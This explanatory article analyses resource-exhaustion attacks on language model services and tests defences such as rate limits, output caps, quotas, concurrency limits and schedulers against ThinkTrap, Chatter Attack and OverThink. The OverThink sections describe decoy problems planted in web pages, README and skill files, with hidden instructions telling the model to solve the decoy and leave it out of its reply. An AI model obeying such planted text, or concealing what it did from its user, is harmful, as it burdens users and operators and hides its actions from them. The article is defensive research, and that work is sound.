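# Rate limits, output caps and quotas as defences against runaway resource use in language model services

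## What the controls limit and what OWASP recommends

A language model service generates text in response to text from a user. Its operator may run the model on its own machines or rent access from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Rate limits restrict how many requests a user may send, output caps restrict how long an answer may be, and quotas restrict how much an account may consume in a day or a month. Operators need these controls for ordinary purposes, such as sharing capacity among customers, and to defend against people who deliberately try to exhaust a service. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such attacks, starts from the fact that computing infrastructure is limited and costly.

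The attacks have two aims. Denial of service makes a service slow or unavailable to its legitimate users, which loses the operator business. Denial of wallet leaves the service running but makes its owner pay for useless work. The owner is often a company that has built a chatbot on a provider's model and pays by the token, the unit of text (often a word or part of one) that models read and write. The provider earns money from the useless work unless it offers free or flat-rate access, in which case it bears the loss itself.

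The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes lists of the main risks in software. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* groups both attacks with the copying of models through their outputs. In each case, an application lets users run the model without adequate control.

### Why requests differ so much in cost

A model reads the whole prompt in one pass, working on all the tokens in parallel, and keeps the intermediate results in memory. It then writes the answer one token at a time, with another pass for each, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A 32,000-token answer therefore takes about 32,000 passes, compared with about 400 for a 400-token answer, and ties up memory on the server for about 80 times as long. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, the short answer takes four seconds and the long one a little over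 five minutes.

Processing input also uses resources, especially in conversations, where the application usually resends the whole history at every turn. If each turn adds *n* tokens, the total input after *k* turns is *nk*(*k* + 1)/2 tokens. Twenty turns of 500 tokens make a conversation of 10,000 tokens, but the total input is 105,000. Reasoning models also generate reasoning tokens while producing an answer, which providers usually bill as output and often hide from the user.

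Neither the length of a question nor the attacker's effort is therefore a good guide to the resources the victim will use. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses the term asymmetric resource consumption when an adversary can cause excessive use "without requiring the adversary to invest equivalent work". A common measure is amplification, the number of tokens a task consumes under attack divided by the number it consumes normally. An attacker who stretches a 400-token answer to 32,000 tokens achieves an amplification of 80.

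### Limits on a single request

An input limit is the longest prompt that the service accepts. Enforcing it takes little computation, because the service can count the tokens before the model runs, and it bounds the computation needed to process the prompt. It does not limit the length of the answer, so it does not stop attacks such as ThinkTrap, whose prompts force very long outputs.

An output cap sets the maximum number of tokens a model may generate for one request. Generation stops when the model reaches the cap, even in the middle of a sentence. This puts a firm limit on the cost of one answer, provided that the cap covers reasoning tokens as well as visible ones. Choosing the cap is hard because long programs and difficult proofs need many tokens, and a cap high enough to allow them also lets an attacker generate that many. The cap also does not limit the number of requests.

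A timeout ends a request that has run too long. At 100 tokens a second, a 60-second timeout should limit an answer to about 6,000 tokens. But it saves computation only if generation stops on the server. When an application times out, it closes its end of the connection. Unless that signal reaches the machine running the model and cancels the job, the model finishes an answer that nobody will receive, and someone pays for it. Automatic retries can double the waste, since the application may send the same request again while the first is still running. An operator can check for this problem by comparing the tokens billed for timed-out requests with the tokens that arrived.

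### Limits on the flow of requests

A request limit caps how many requests one user, IP address or API key (the secret string that identifies an account) can send in a given time. It stops a simple flood of requests, but it doesn't limit how much work each request causes, and an attacker with many accounts gets a separate allowance for each one.

Many services enforce such limits with the token bucket algorithm. The "tokens" in the name are permits and have nothing to do with text. Picture a bucket that holds at most *B* permits and refills at a steady rate of *r* permits per second. Each request takes one permit out, and the service refuses any request that finds the bucket empty. Over a time *t*, the work admitted is at most

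*B* + *rt*

because every permit spent was either in the bucket at the start, where there was room for *B*, or flowed in afterwards. With *B* = 10 and a refill of ten permits a minute, a user can send up to 20 requests in the first minute and 14,410 in a day. *B* sets the largest burst and *r* the long-run rate. A plain counter that resets on the minute is looser in one respect: a user can spend one minute's allowance in its last second and the next minute's allowance a second later.

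The same algorithm can enforce a token limit by counting the tokens that one user or key consumes in a given time, instead of counting requests. The service doesn't know how long an answer will be when the request arrives. It can reserve the full output cap in advance and release what the model doesn't use, which wastes capacity, or it can count tokens as the model generates them. If it counts them this way and lets answers in progress finish after the limit is reached, the total can exceed the limit by the number of tokens those answers had left to generate.

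Anthropic's *Rate limits*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens, enforced with a token bucket. In the lowest of the three sets of standard limits, a customer may send Claude Opus 5.5 4,000 requests and receive 400,000 output tokens a minute. That allows 100 output tokens per request at the full request rate, so a customer whose answers average more than that, about a short paragraph, will reach the output token limit before the request limit.

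Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them and ignores the caller's own output cap when applying its rate limit, so setting a high cap does not use up more of the limit. This suits honest customers but removes one reason to set the cap low. Tokens read from a cache, where the service keeps text it has already processed, do not count towards the standard input limit. If four-fifths of the input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million. A further "ramp limit" holds each minute's use to one step above the customer's recent peak, which slows a sudden surge but does not stop a gradual increase.

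All of these limits apply to the customer's whole organisation, not to each of its users. A company whose chatbot serves ten thousand people has one allowance for all of them, and one abusive user can use it all up unless the company sets limits for each user. Anthropic lets customers divide the allowance among "workspaces", so that excessive use in one project doesn't use up the others' share.

A concurrency limit bounds how many requests one user may have running at once. Unlike a request limit, it accounts for how long each request takes. The average number of requests in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one takes. A user who sends ten requests a minute, each taking four seconds, has less than one in progress on average. If each takes 320 seconds, the average is about 53. A concurrency limit of two would leave the first pattern of use almost unaffected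 and refuse most requests in the second. It would not bound the day's total, since a user could keep two requests running around the clock.

### Limits on totals and on money

A quota is a user's total allowance over a longer period, such as a day or a month. It works because honest users do not use the service at full speed around the clock. A quota alone does not prevent bursts, so an attacker can use up a month's quota in an hour and slow the service for everyone else during that time.

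A spending cap is the amount a customer can spend before the service stops accepting its requests. Anthropic sets monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 on its three standard tiers, and customers may choose a lower figure. A customer who reaches the tier's cap loses access until the first day of the next month, unless it obtains a higher limit sooner. The cap limits the financial loss but does not protect availability. An attacker who draws 400,000 output tokens a minute, at an illustrative price of $15 per million, spends $6 a minute and reaches a $500 cap in 83 minutes. The denial-of-wallet attack then also causes a denial of service, because the company's real users get errors, possibly for weeks.

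A spending cap also depends on an accurate count. Microsoft describes two ways to keep count when agents (programs in which a model makes many calls in pursuit of one task) run in several processes. A strict check consults a shared record of spending before every call, which adds a network round trip. The default avoids that delay by reading a local copy and correcting the shared record just after the call, so it misses calls in progress. With a 32,000-token output cap and the same $15 price, each of those calls can add up to $0.48 in output. A hundred of them could therefore overshoot the spending cap by $48, which is tolerable only because the output cap limits each call.

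Monitoring records use and warns someone when it looks abnormal. It is easy to mistake for a limit, but it doesn't restrict use by itself. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) points out that OpenAI's documentation distinguishes a spend alert, which notifies the team and lets requests continue, from a separate hard-limit setting, which makes requests fail once tracked spending reaches the chosen amount.

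### The worst-case bill

These limits make it possible to work out the most that one account can cost. For *R* requests in a period, with at most *I* input and *O* output tokens per request, at prices *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> per token, the bill is at most

*R* × (*I* × *p*<sub>in</sub> + *O* × *p*<sub>out</sub>)

Under a fixed request limit, the cost of output depends on how long the answers are. An account limited to 10 requests a minute can send 14,400 a day. With an output cap of 32,000 tokens and a price of $15 per million output tokens, those requests could produce up to 460.8 million tokens, costing $6,912. If the answers were 400 tokens long, the output from the same number of requests would cost $86.40.

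The table keeps the limit of 10 requests a minute and changes or adds one control in each row. Its figures are based on a rate of 100 tokens a second and leave out the small extra burst that a full bucket allows.

| Control, on top of 10 requests a minute | Most output tokens in a day | Most the output can cost in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Output cap of 32,000 tokens | 460.8 million | $6,912 |
| The same, with a 60-second timeout that stops generation | 86.4 million | $1,296 |
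| The same, with a limit of 40,000 output tokens a minute | 57.6 million | $864 |
| Output cap of 2,000 tokens instead | 28.8 million | $432 |
| Output cap of 32,000 tokens, two requests at a time | 17.3 million | $259.20 |
| Output cap of 32,000 tokens, quota of 1 million output tokens a day | 1 million | $15 |

The low output cap would cut off every long answer, including answers to legitimate requests. The limit of 40,000 tokens a minute is much less restrictive. One long answer at this speed uses only 6,000 tokens a minute, so a user who occasionally needs one would never notice the limit, and the worst case still falls by seven-eighths. The daily quota works best, and it allows 2,500 answers of ordinary length or 31 of the longest.

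Input can matter as much as output. If the service also accepts prompts of 100,000 tokens at, say, $3 per million, the same 14,400 requests add $4,320. The formula also covers only one account. A thousand free accounts, each capped at $15 a day, can still cost $15,000 a day, and only a spending cap on the whole service would prevent that.

### Three editions of OWASP's advice

OWASP's list of ten risks for language model applications has covered runaway consumption since 2023, and its advice has changed a good deal. The 2023 entry, OWASP's *LLM04*, is called "Model Denial of Service" and lists seven measures, including limits on input size, request limits for each user or address, a ceiling on queued actions, and monitoring. Another is to cap resource use per request or step, so that complex requests "execute more slowly". Slowing a request down protects the other users of the machine but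 does little to reduce the bill, because a provider that charges by the token charges the same amount however fast the tokens are processed.

By 2025 the entry had become "Unbounded Consumption", which named denial of wallet as a danger and listed 15 measures against the whole group of risks. About half of the measures directly address consumption, including input limits, request limits with user quotas, timeouts and throttling, and limits on queued actions. Many of the others, such as watermarking and a model inventory, have more to do with theft and governance. The list includes neither an output-token cap nor a spending cap. The closest measure is a general instruction to manage resources so that no single user or request takes too much, and a developer would have to work out a cap from that. OWASP described denial of wallet in this edition as the result of a "high volume of operations".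 Counting requests is a sensible defence against that kind of attack, but a weak one against the account in the example above, which runs up $6,912 at ten requests a minute.

The August 2026 edition moves the risk from tenth place to sixth, as LLM06:2026, the largest rise on the list. Three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and one-quarter from a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, so the rise is better evidence of what practitioners fear than of how often such attacks occur. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a security company, reports that the entry now focuses on cost asymmetry. Attackers can set off "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves", and limiting the number of requests is no longer enough. The new edition adds cost controls that take account of tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers for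 agents. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another security firm, lists the same three additions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP still advises quotas on how many requests a single source may send.

A circuit breaker applies to an agent's whole run. An agent may make dozens of calls for one task, each within its output cap, and still use a lot of resources in total if it falls into a loop or keeps handing work to further agents. As Citadelo describes OWASP's recommendation, a circuit breaker limits how deeply calls can nest and how long loops can continue. In Microsoft's version, a tripped breaker refuses every later call in that run. A milder setting lets the run continue but changes the next call, for example by switching to a cheaper model or shortening the prompt.

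## Prompts that force long outputs, tested against request limits and output caps

A request limit doesn't restrict the length of answers, so a user who can make the model write long ones needs few requests to do harm. Research on this weakness began before chatbots were in wide use. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed that two inputs of the same length can make a neural network use very different amounts of energy and time. They called the most demanding inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy. A sponge attack uses such an input against a service. To find these inputs, a program measured the energy or time that each input in a large pool used, kept the most demanding tenth and varied those to make the next pool.

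The damage depended on whether the amount of computation could vary between inputs. Image classifiers, which run the same steps for every picture, used only 1% to 3% more energy. The effect was far larger on translation models, which keep generating text until they produce an end marker. In *Sponge Examples*, one English–German model used 28 times as much energy on a sponge input as on ordinary text of the same length, although an English–French model used only about four times as much. On Microsoft's public translation service, a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds and produced thousands of characters of output. Six seconds is long for such a short input, though the 6,000-fold increase is largely due to the very low starting figure.

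Shumailov and colleagues assumed no limit on requests and sent about 200,000 of them to the Microsoft service. Under a limit of ten requests a minute, that would have taken about two weeks. A request limit can therefore slow the search for a sponge, but it does little to stop an attacker who has already found one.

They proposed planning for the worst case instead of the average. Before release, the operator measures how much energy normal inputs use and sets a cut-off, and any input that exceeds it gets an error message. This limits the energy that one input can use. In a self-driving car, an error message is itself a failure, so they wanted such systems built to cope with the worst case, with a safe fallback. Language model services apply the cut-off as an output cap or a timeout. It was easier to set for a translator, because a correct translation of a short sentence is short, whereas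 a chatbot's legitimate answers range from one word to tens of thousands of tokens.

The original method works poorly on today's models. The translation models of 2020 had one part that read the source text and another that wrote the translation. Some of the extra computation came from packing many tokens into a short input, which gave the writing part more to consult at every step. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this fails against current chatbots, which lack that division. Services now also tend to measure input in tokens, so packing them into fewer characters doesn't help the attacker. When Li and colleagues tried the original search on eight recent models, it mostly found prompts that produced shorter outputs than their own method did with the same budget, although it did better on one small model when the budget was very low.

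### ThinkTrap

ThinkTrap searches for short prompts that make a model write at great length, using only the length of the model's replies. For four of the eight models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Li and colleagues needed only 10,000 tokens of searching to find a prompt that produced more than 4,000 tokens. The others took up to 100,000 tokens and less than an hour. The most expensive example they priced cost $0.44. A request limit that would have delayed the 2020 search by two weeks is no obstacle to this one. However, the prompts are less portable. Those made for one model usually drew fewer than 800 tokens from unrelated models, so an attacker has to search again for each new target.

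For ethical reasons, Li and colleagues sent commercial services only a limited number of queries and ran their load tests on private servers, so these trials do not show that any commercial service slowed down. An output of 4,096 tokens, the most the search allowed, is within the normal range for a hard question.

On a server with 16 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, only five attack requests a minute increased response times up to 100-fold and cut throughput to as little as 1% of its original level. In extreme cases the service failed completely. Li and colleagues report this in their introduction but give neither the output cap in force nor the server's normal capacity, so the result can't be scaled to other hardware.

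### Why five requests a minute can be enough

Concurrency limits are based on Little's law, by which the average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate times the average duration. If a model writes 50 tokens a second for each request, a 32,000-token answer takes 640 seconds, or 10.7 minutes. An attacker who sends five such requests a minute therefore keeps about 53 in progress. Each occupies a slot, meaning a share of the server's memory and computing time. An output cap of 4,000 tokens cuts the number of slots the attacker occupies to about 7.

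Suppose the server has 40 slots and handles requests in order of arrival. With no cap below 32,000 tokens, it can finish 40 attack requests every 10.7 minutes, or 3.75 a minute, but five arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 1.25 requests a minute. After an hour, about 75 requests are waiting, and a user whose question normally takes eight seconds to answer waits 20 minutes, about 150 times as long as usual. With the 4,000-token cap, the attack fills 7 of the 40 slots and no queue forms. The difference is this large because a queue keeps growing for as long as demand exceeds capacity, even by a little. Real servers can fare worse, since each answer slows down as the slots fill, and slower answers keep more slots occupied.

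In a second test, Li and colleagues ran a small model on four consumer graphics cards (Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti) and sent ten attack prompts a minute with an output cap of 32,768 tokens. Each prompt caused about four minutes of computation, so Little's law predicts that about 40 would be in progress before the first ones finished. Consistent with this, response times climbed steadily until about the 40th prompt and then a little less steeply. After the 80th, memory ran out and many requests failed.

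Li and colleagues then lowered the cap. At 1,024 tokens the server behaved almost as badly as before, and at 256 it still slowed markedly. Only a cap of 128 tokens, about a paragraph, kept it stable. They conclude that output caps are not a practical defence, but the arithmetic suggests that the server was too small for ordinary use by a handful of people. Ten requests a minute, capped at 256 tokens, require at most 43 tokens a second from the whole server. Ten ordinary questions a minute with 400-token answers would require 67, so no reasonable cap could have kept the server stable. The test is a fair warning to someone who runs a model on a spare machine, but it is weak evidence about caps on a service built for its load.

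Large commercial services are harder to fill. If a provider has 10,000 slots and one account can fill 53, that account takes about half a percent of them, and an attacker would need about 190 accounts to fill them all. At the illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens, each account would run up $2.40 a minute, or about $450 a minute in total. Charging by the token therefore helps protect the provider's availability. It does not help on a free tier or a company's public chatbot, where the attacker pays nothing and the owner bears the cost, even if no other user notices a delay. Direct evidence from large services is scarce, and Zhang and colleagues list the difficulty of studying closed commercial systems among the main gaps in the field.

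### Concurrency limits and scheduling by tokens served

With a concurrency limit of two, the attacker in the example holds two slots instead of 53. Lowering the output cap from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens would not free any more slots, because the attacker would refill each one as soon as it emptied. An operator with a concurrency limit can therefore set a higher output cap. The concurrency limit also restricts honest customers who run many jobs at once, such as a company summarising a thousand documents overnight, so they need to arrange a higher limit.

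Another defence is to change the order in which the server handles requests. Li and colleagues tested one version on a server with eight Ascend processors and a larger model, again under ten attack requests a minute. The server generated up to 1,024 tokens for each request per turn, then paused any unfinished request, saved its state and sent it to the back of the queue. A 400-token answer finishes in its first turn, while a 32,000-token answer goes back to the queue 31 times. This kept the service running under attack from a single user. A detector that stopped answers with too many repeated phrases protected the server for only several tens of attack prompts, because ThinkTrap's outputs repeat the same ideas in different words. Inspecting every answer also slowed the server from the start.

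It is unclear whether Li and colleagues' scheduler pauses long requests or ends them. They describe the requests as paused and resumed, but in explaining why the defence worked they write that the server terminates decoding at the limit. Pausing leaves the total amount of work unchanged and only affects who waits, while terminating would amount to an output cap. Paused requests also still need storage for their saved state, so a scheduler works best alongside a limit on how many requests one user may have open. Li and colleagues acknowledge that honest users' long mathematical or planning tasks were also interrupted often and took much longer.

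A fairer variant counts the tokens each user has received and next serves whoever has received the fewest. Unlike a fixed cap, it doesn't restrict anyone while the server has spare capacity. If 20 honest users and one attacker each request more than the server can handle, each gets one twenty-first of its capacity, and the attacker's long outputs mostly delay the attacker's own requests.

These defences all depend on knowing who the user is. Under the fair scheduler, the same attacker gets half of the server with 20 accounts. With 27 accounts and two requests on each, the attacker has 54 slots and can repeat the original attack. Li and colleagues warn that several attackers at once would also congest their scheduler. An operator can make accounts harder to get, for example by asking for a payment card, or put one shared ceiling on all unverified accounts. The shared ceiling holds however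 many accounts the attacker opens, but honest new users then compete with the attacker for the capacity it allows.

### Chatter Attack and the effect of many accounts

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer attack along with the most thorough test of these controls so far. The attack adds a short string of text to an ordinary question so that a reasoning model starts by expressing doubt and keeps reconsidering. On a set of school arithmetic problems, it increased a small DeepSeek model's output from 424 tokens per answer to 13,346, an amplification of 31.5. This version needs full access to the model's internals, which an attacker has only if the model is openly available. A version that doesn't need this access reached an amplification of 18.5.

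Both figures come from the most vulnerable of three models. With full access, the amplification on the same problems was 7.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 3.3 for the larger QwQ-32b. When Miao and colleagues sent strings made for small models to commercial services, average output on these problems rose by about a quarter for DeepSeek-R1 and slightly more than doubled for OpenAI's o3.

To measure the effect on a service, they ran the small DeepSeek model on a single Nvidia A800, a data-centre card, at 20 requests a minute. When two of the 20 requests each minute were attacks, the wait for the first token doubled or tripled, and generation slowed from about 80 tokens a second to below 60. They then tested the version of the attack that needs no internal access against a range of defences. The attacker had 20 accounts and five IP addresses, and the honest traffic came from 200 accounts. The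 table shows some of their results.

| Condition | Requests in progress | Wait for first token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| Output cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 |
| Limits per user of 20 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute | 16.4 | 42.9 | 56.0 |
| Spending cap of $5 per account, attacker uses one account | 13.2 | 33.3 | 64.5 |
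| The same, attacker rotates accounts | 15.6 | 53.8 | 45.8 |
| Blocking of suspicious addresses, attacker uses one address | 7.4 | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| The same, attacker rotates addresses | 19.3 | 43.8 | 52.9 |
| Second model looks for excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 31.4 | 67.5 |
| Early termination of suspicious answers | 26.0 | 68.0 | 44.2 |

Miao and colleagues stress that no defence fully restored the service, but that is a demanding standard. The output cap removed about three-quarters of the extra requests in progress and more than half of the added delay, and it did not require judging which users were hostile. The attack, at two requests a minute, also put only a measurable burden on the service in these runs, well short of a denial of service. It added 18 milliseconds before the first token, which is too short for a person to notice, and the part of the card's memory that holds answers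 in progress was only 17% full.

The per-user limits failed because spreading the attack over 20 accounts kept each account well below them. At two attack requests a minute, each account sent one request every ten minutes, when the limit allowed 200. The attack answers averaged 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, and each account could receive 100,000 in ten minutes. Rotating accounts also defeated the spending cap. Each account's five dollars bought about 100,000 output tokens, so the 20 accounts could receive two million in total, more than the whole attack needed. The cap's weak result against a single account is harder to explain, because the account's allowance should have run out after about ten of the run's roughly one hundred attack answers.

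Blocking an address for ten minutes after three very long answers in a row worked well when the attack came from one address, but not at all when it came from five. The second model, which checked finished answers for needless reasoning, limited the number of requests in progress as well as the output cap did, but it missed up to 65.6% of the attacks. It also acts only after the service has generated the answer. Early termination seemed to make matters worse, which Miao and colleagues attribute to new attack requests quickly taking up the capacity it freed. But requests in this test arrived at a fixed rate, so ending some of them sooner should have reduced the number in progress. A fault in the set-up is a more likely explanation than a flaw in early termination itself.

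### How low a cap can go

Unlike any detector or per-user limit, an output cap holds even for prompts that nobody has invented yet. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, trained a program to write prompts that delay the end of an answer, and in 46% of trials only the token limit stopped the output. The cap also limits amplification to the cap divided by the normal answer length. Miao and colleagues let the small DeepSeek model write up to 16,384 tokens, so an answer that normally took 424 could grow at most 39-fold. A cap of 4,096 would have kept the growth below tenfold.

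Such a cap would also cut off legitimate answers. On Miao and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the attack raised the average output of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large current model, from 240 tokens to 2,860, or about 12 times as many. Without any attack, the same model averaged 3,267 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 5,980 on technical tasks in a computer terminal. A cap low enough to stop the attack on easy questions would cut short most legitimate answers to hard ones, and a reasoning model stopped before it finishes thinking may return no answer at all.

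Asking the model to be brief is gentler but less reliable. Two such instructions reduced the small DeepSeek model's average output under attack from 13,346 tokens to 7,809 and 5,088, still at least 12 times the normal length. Zhang and colleagues find that most published methods for shortening a model's reasoning were designed for efficiency in ordinary use, not to withstand an attacker.

The conflict is sharpest for a general assistant, which has to accept both arithmetic and research problems. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries can cap outputs at 1,000 tokens and lose almost nothing. A service with mixed uses can set a low cap by default and a high one for tasks that need it, and allow each account only one or two long requests at a time.

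## Decoy problems hidden in documents, tested against output caps and user quotas

Unlike ThinkTrap and Chatter Attack, the reasoning-slowdown attack described in *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) does not require the attacker to send the resource-heavy requests. The attacker plants a harmless-looking but laborious problem, called a decoy, in a web page, a file or a code repository. When an innocent user later asks an assistant a question and the assistant fetches that content, the reasoning model works through the decoy before it answers. The study first appeared in February 2025, and later revisions added more models and coding agents.

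### Why the model solves the decoy and still answers correctly

A language model receives the user's question and the fetched page as one continuous text. It has no reliable way to separate reference material from instructions, so an instruction on the page to solve a problem first can work as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Most injections are meant to change the answer or make the model do something harmful, whereas OverThink only lengthens the reasoning.

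Reasoning models write more when a problem takes more steps, even if it doesn't look hard to a person. Kumar and colleagues measured three models, which averaged 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The answer can stay correct because the decoy adds work but leaves the facts the user needs on the page. The planted text also includes an instruction to keep the decoy out of the reply. A correct answer helps the attacker, since a wrong one might lead the user to inspect the page. In a trial on ChatGPT with a doctored document about Mars landings, the reply correctly stated that no human had landed on Mars, and the only trace of the decoy was the odd phrase "in a fun twist, true".

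The user therefore sees a normal answer after a longer wait. OpenAI and Anthropic don't show customers the raw reasoning, but they bill for all of it. Each response does include a count of its reasoning tokens, according to the documentation pages *Reasoning models* (OpenAI) and *Steering thinking* (Anthropic). An operator who records the count can notice a rise but not its cause.

### Results on nine models

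Kumar and colleagues inserted decoys into the text supplied with questions from three public sets. SQuAD has questions about short Wikipedia passages, FreshQA has general-knowledge questions that come with whole articles, and MuSR has longer puzzles, such as murder mysteries. The table shows average reasoning tokens for six of the nine models, using one decoy that works on any page. The figures for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are based on 100 questions from each set.

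| Model | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, with decoy | FreshQA, normal | FreshQA, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 160 | 7,440 (46×) | 570 | 7,150 (13×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 | 6,120 (39×) | 450 | 5,820 (13×) |
| Grok | 430 | 11,730 (27×) | 960 | 10,590 (11×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 | 4,450 (20×) | 550 | 3,190 (6×) |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 2,940 (20×) | 560 | 3,610 (6×) |
| Mistral | 260 | 3,490 (13×) | 1,050 | 3,600 (3×) |

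The 46-fold increase owes a lot to how easy SQuAD is. With the decoy, o1 used between 7,100 and 7,800 reasoning tokens on every kind of question, so the decoy cost roughly 6,000 to 7,000 tokens whatever the user asked. At the illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens, that is about ten cents a question. The amplification is large where the normal cost is tiny, and the extra cost is a better guide to the owner's loss. (For FreshQA, the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 13 times and its conclusion 27 times. The table supports 13.)

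Accuracy on the factual questions hardly changed for most models. On FreshQA, no model's accuracy moved by more than five percentage points, and on SQuAD only Grok lost more than one point, falling from 100% to 90%. Accuracy changed more on the puzzles, with Claude 3.7, for example, falling from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries.

Models also differed in how readily they worked on the decoy problems. On the MuSR puzzles, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at most doubled in length. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a model called the decoy inappropriate and unrelated, then solved the mystery from the story alone. In another, the decoy was so long that the model skipped the calculations and assumed a result. All nine models are older than today's leading ones, which may be better or worse at ignoring decoys.

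An attacker may not need to tailor the decoy to each model. In a test on five questions, text optimised against o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than text optimised against DeepSeek-R1 itself. Text optimised against the smaller o1-mini only tripled o1's reasoning. ThinkTrap's prompts, by contrast, usually lost most of their effect on unrelated models.

For coding agents, Kumar and colleagues built 90 poisoned samples and 90 clean ones, split equally among README files, source code and skill files, which hold instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, had to write small Python programs such as a blackjack game. The largest reported increase is 12.7 times in the paper's main text but 17 times in its abstract. The agents sometimes wrote a short program to solve the decoy instead of reasoning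 through it.

These experiments measure what happens once a model has read the decoy. The researchers put the decoys into copies of articles and into synthetic repositories, so the results don't show how often an assistant would fetch a poisoned page from the open web.

### What an output cap does to the attack

In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asks about the first human landing on Mars. The model generates 384 reasoning tokens with the clean article and 10,624 with the poisoned one, nearly 28 times as many. At $15 per million tokens, the cost of the reasoning rises from 0.6 cents to 16 cents.

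A cap of 12,000 tokens has no effect, because the reasoning and a short answer fit under it. A cap of 4,000 stops the model at about ten times the normal cost, or six cents. In that case, whether the user gets any answer depends on how the provider counts tokens.

OpenAI and Anthropic both apply the output cap to reasoning and visible text combined, so the reasoning, which comes first, can use up the whole allowance. OpenAI warns that a response may stop before any visible text appears, and that the customer still pays for the input and the reasoning. *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports this problem, with blank replies and a non-zero count of output tokens.

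Under the 4,000-token cap, the user in the example would probably get an empty reply. Many people would ask again, and some applications retry automatically. Three attempts use 12,000 tokens, more than the attack would have consumed with no cap. The cap also turns hidden token use into a visible failure, which gives the operator something to investigate but lets the attacker stop an assistant from answering questions about a chosen page.

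A cap this low would also cut off legitimate questions that need more reasoning. OpenAI says its reasoning models normally use between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and advises developers who are new to them to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. A cap that follows this advice allows more than twice as many tokens as the attack needs.

An input limit doesn't help either. On both SQuAD and FreshQA, the decoy added only about 340 tokens to o1's input, too few to stand out in an article of 7,000 tokens.

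### Why request limits miss the attack and quotas charge the victim

A request limit does not stop a decoy problem, because a real user has asked one question at a normal pace. A limit on output tokens per minute, such as 40,000, does little more, because a single long answer stays well within it.

A daily quota does count the tokens, but it counts them against the user who asked the question. Suppose each user may receive 100,000 output tokens a day, and the visible answer in the Mars example takes 100. The user could ask about 200 such questions with clean pages but only nine with poisoned ones. After that, the service would refuse the user's requests, while the attacker, who may not even have an account, would be unaffected. A rule that blocks anyone who receives several very long answers in a row would also block the victims.

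The quota still limits the operator's loss on any one user, but it gives much less protection when the attack reaches many users once each. If assistants run by one company read a poisoned page 10,000 times in a day for 10,000 different people, the extra reasoning uses 102 million tokens, which cost $1,536. Each person has used only about a tenth of the quota, so nobody reaches the limit. Requiring a payment card from new users doesn't help, because all the accounts are genuine.

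A developer who uses a coding agent through an API sees the wasted tokens on the bill, while users of a free or flat-rate chatbot notice only slower answers or an allowance that runs out early. A quota would be fairer if it excluded tokens caused by a poisoned page, but the operator would first have to identify the page.

### Filtering, paraphrasing and guardrails

Kumar and colleagues tested three kinds of defence that act on the document before the reasoning model reads it. Filtering uses another model, GPT-4o, to keep only the passages relevant to the user's question. Paraphrasing uses GPT-4o to rewrite the whole document to try to break up the decoy. Guardrails are classifiers that check for harmful content or injected instructions.

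The main test used the MuSR puzzles. It compared the general decoy with one tailored to the subject of the document.

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 544 | 60% |
| None | General | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | General | 3,034 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 454 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 40% |

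The three guardrails, Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, made no difference to the general decoy. A maths problem contains nothing harmful, so a classifier trained to find dangerous requests is unlikely to flag it.

Filtering failed against the general decoy. It cut the input from 1,520 tokens to 378, but the reasoning stayed almost as long, and every answer was about the decoy instead of the mystery. The filter had apparently kept the planted problem and removed the story. In an earlier test of o1 on five FreshQA questions, filtering cut reasoning to its normal length or less, and every answer was correct. Irrelevant text is easy to discard when a factual question may need only one sentence from an article, whereas a clue in a mystery can be anywhere. Kumar and colleagues add that o1 may have already learned the facts in training and not needed the article.

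Paraphrasing was just as inconsistent. It eliminated the general decoy's effect on the puzzles, but the same kind of decoy still increased reasoning about tenfold after paraphrasing in the earlier FreshQA test.

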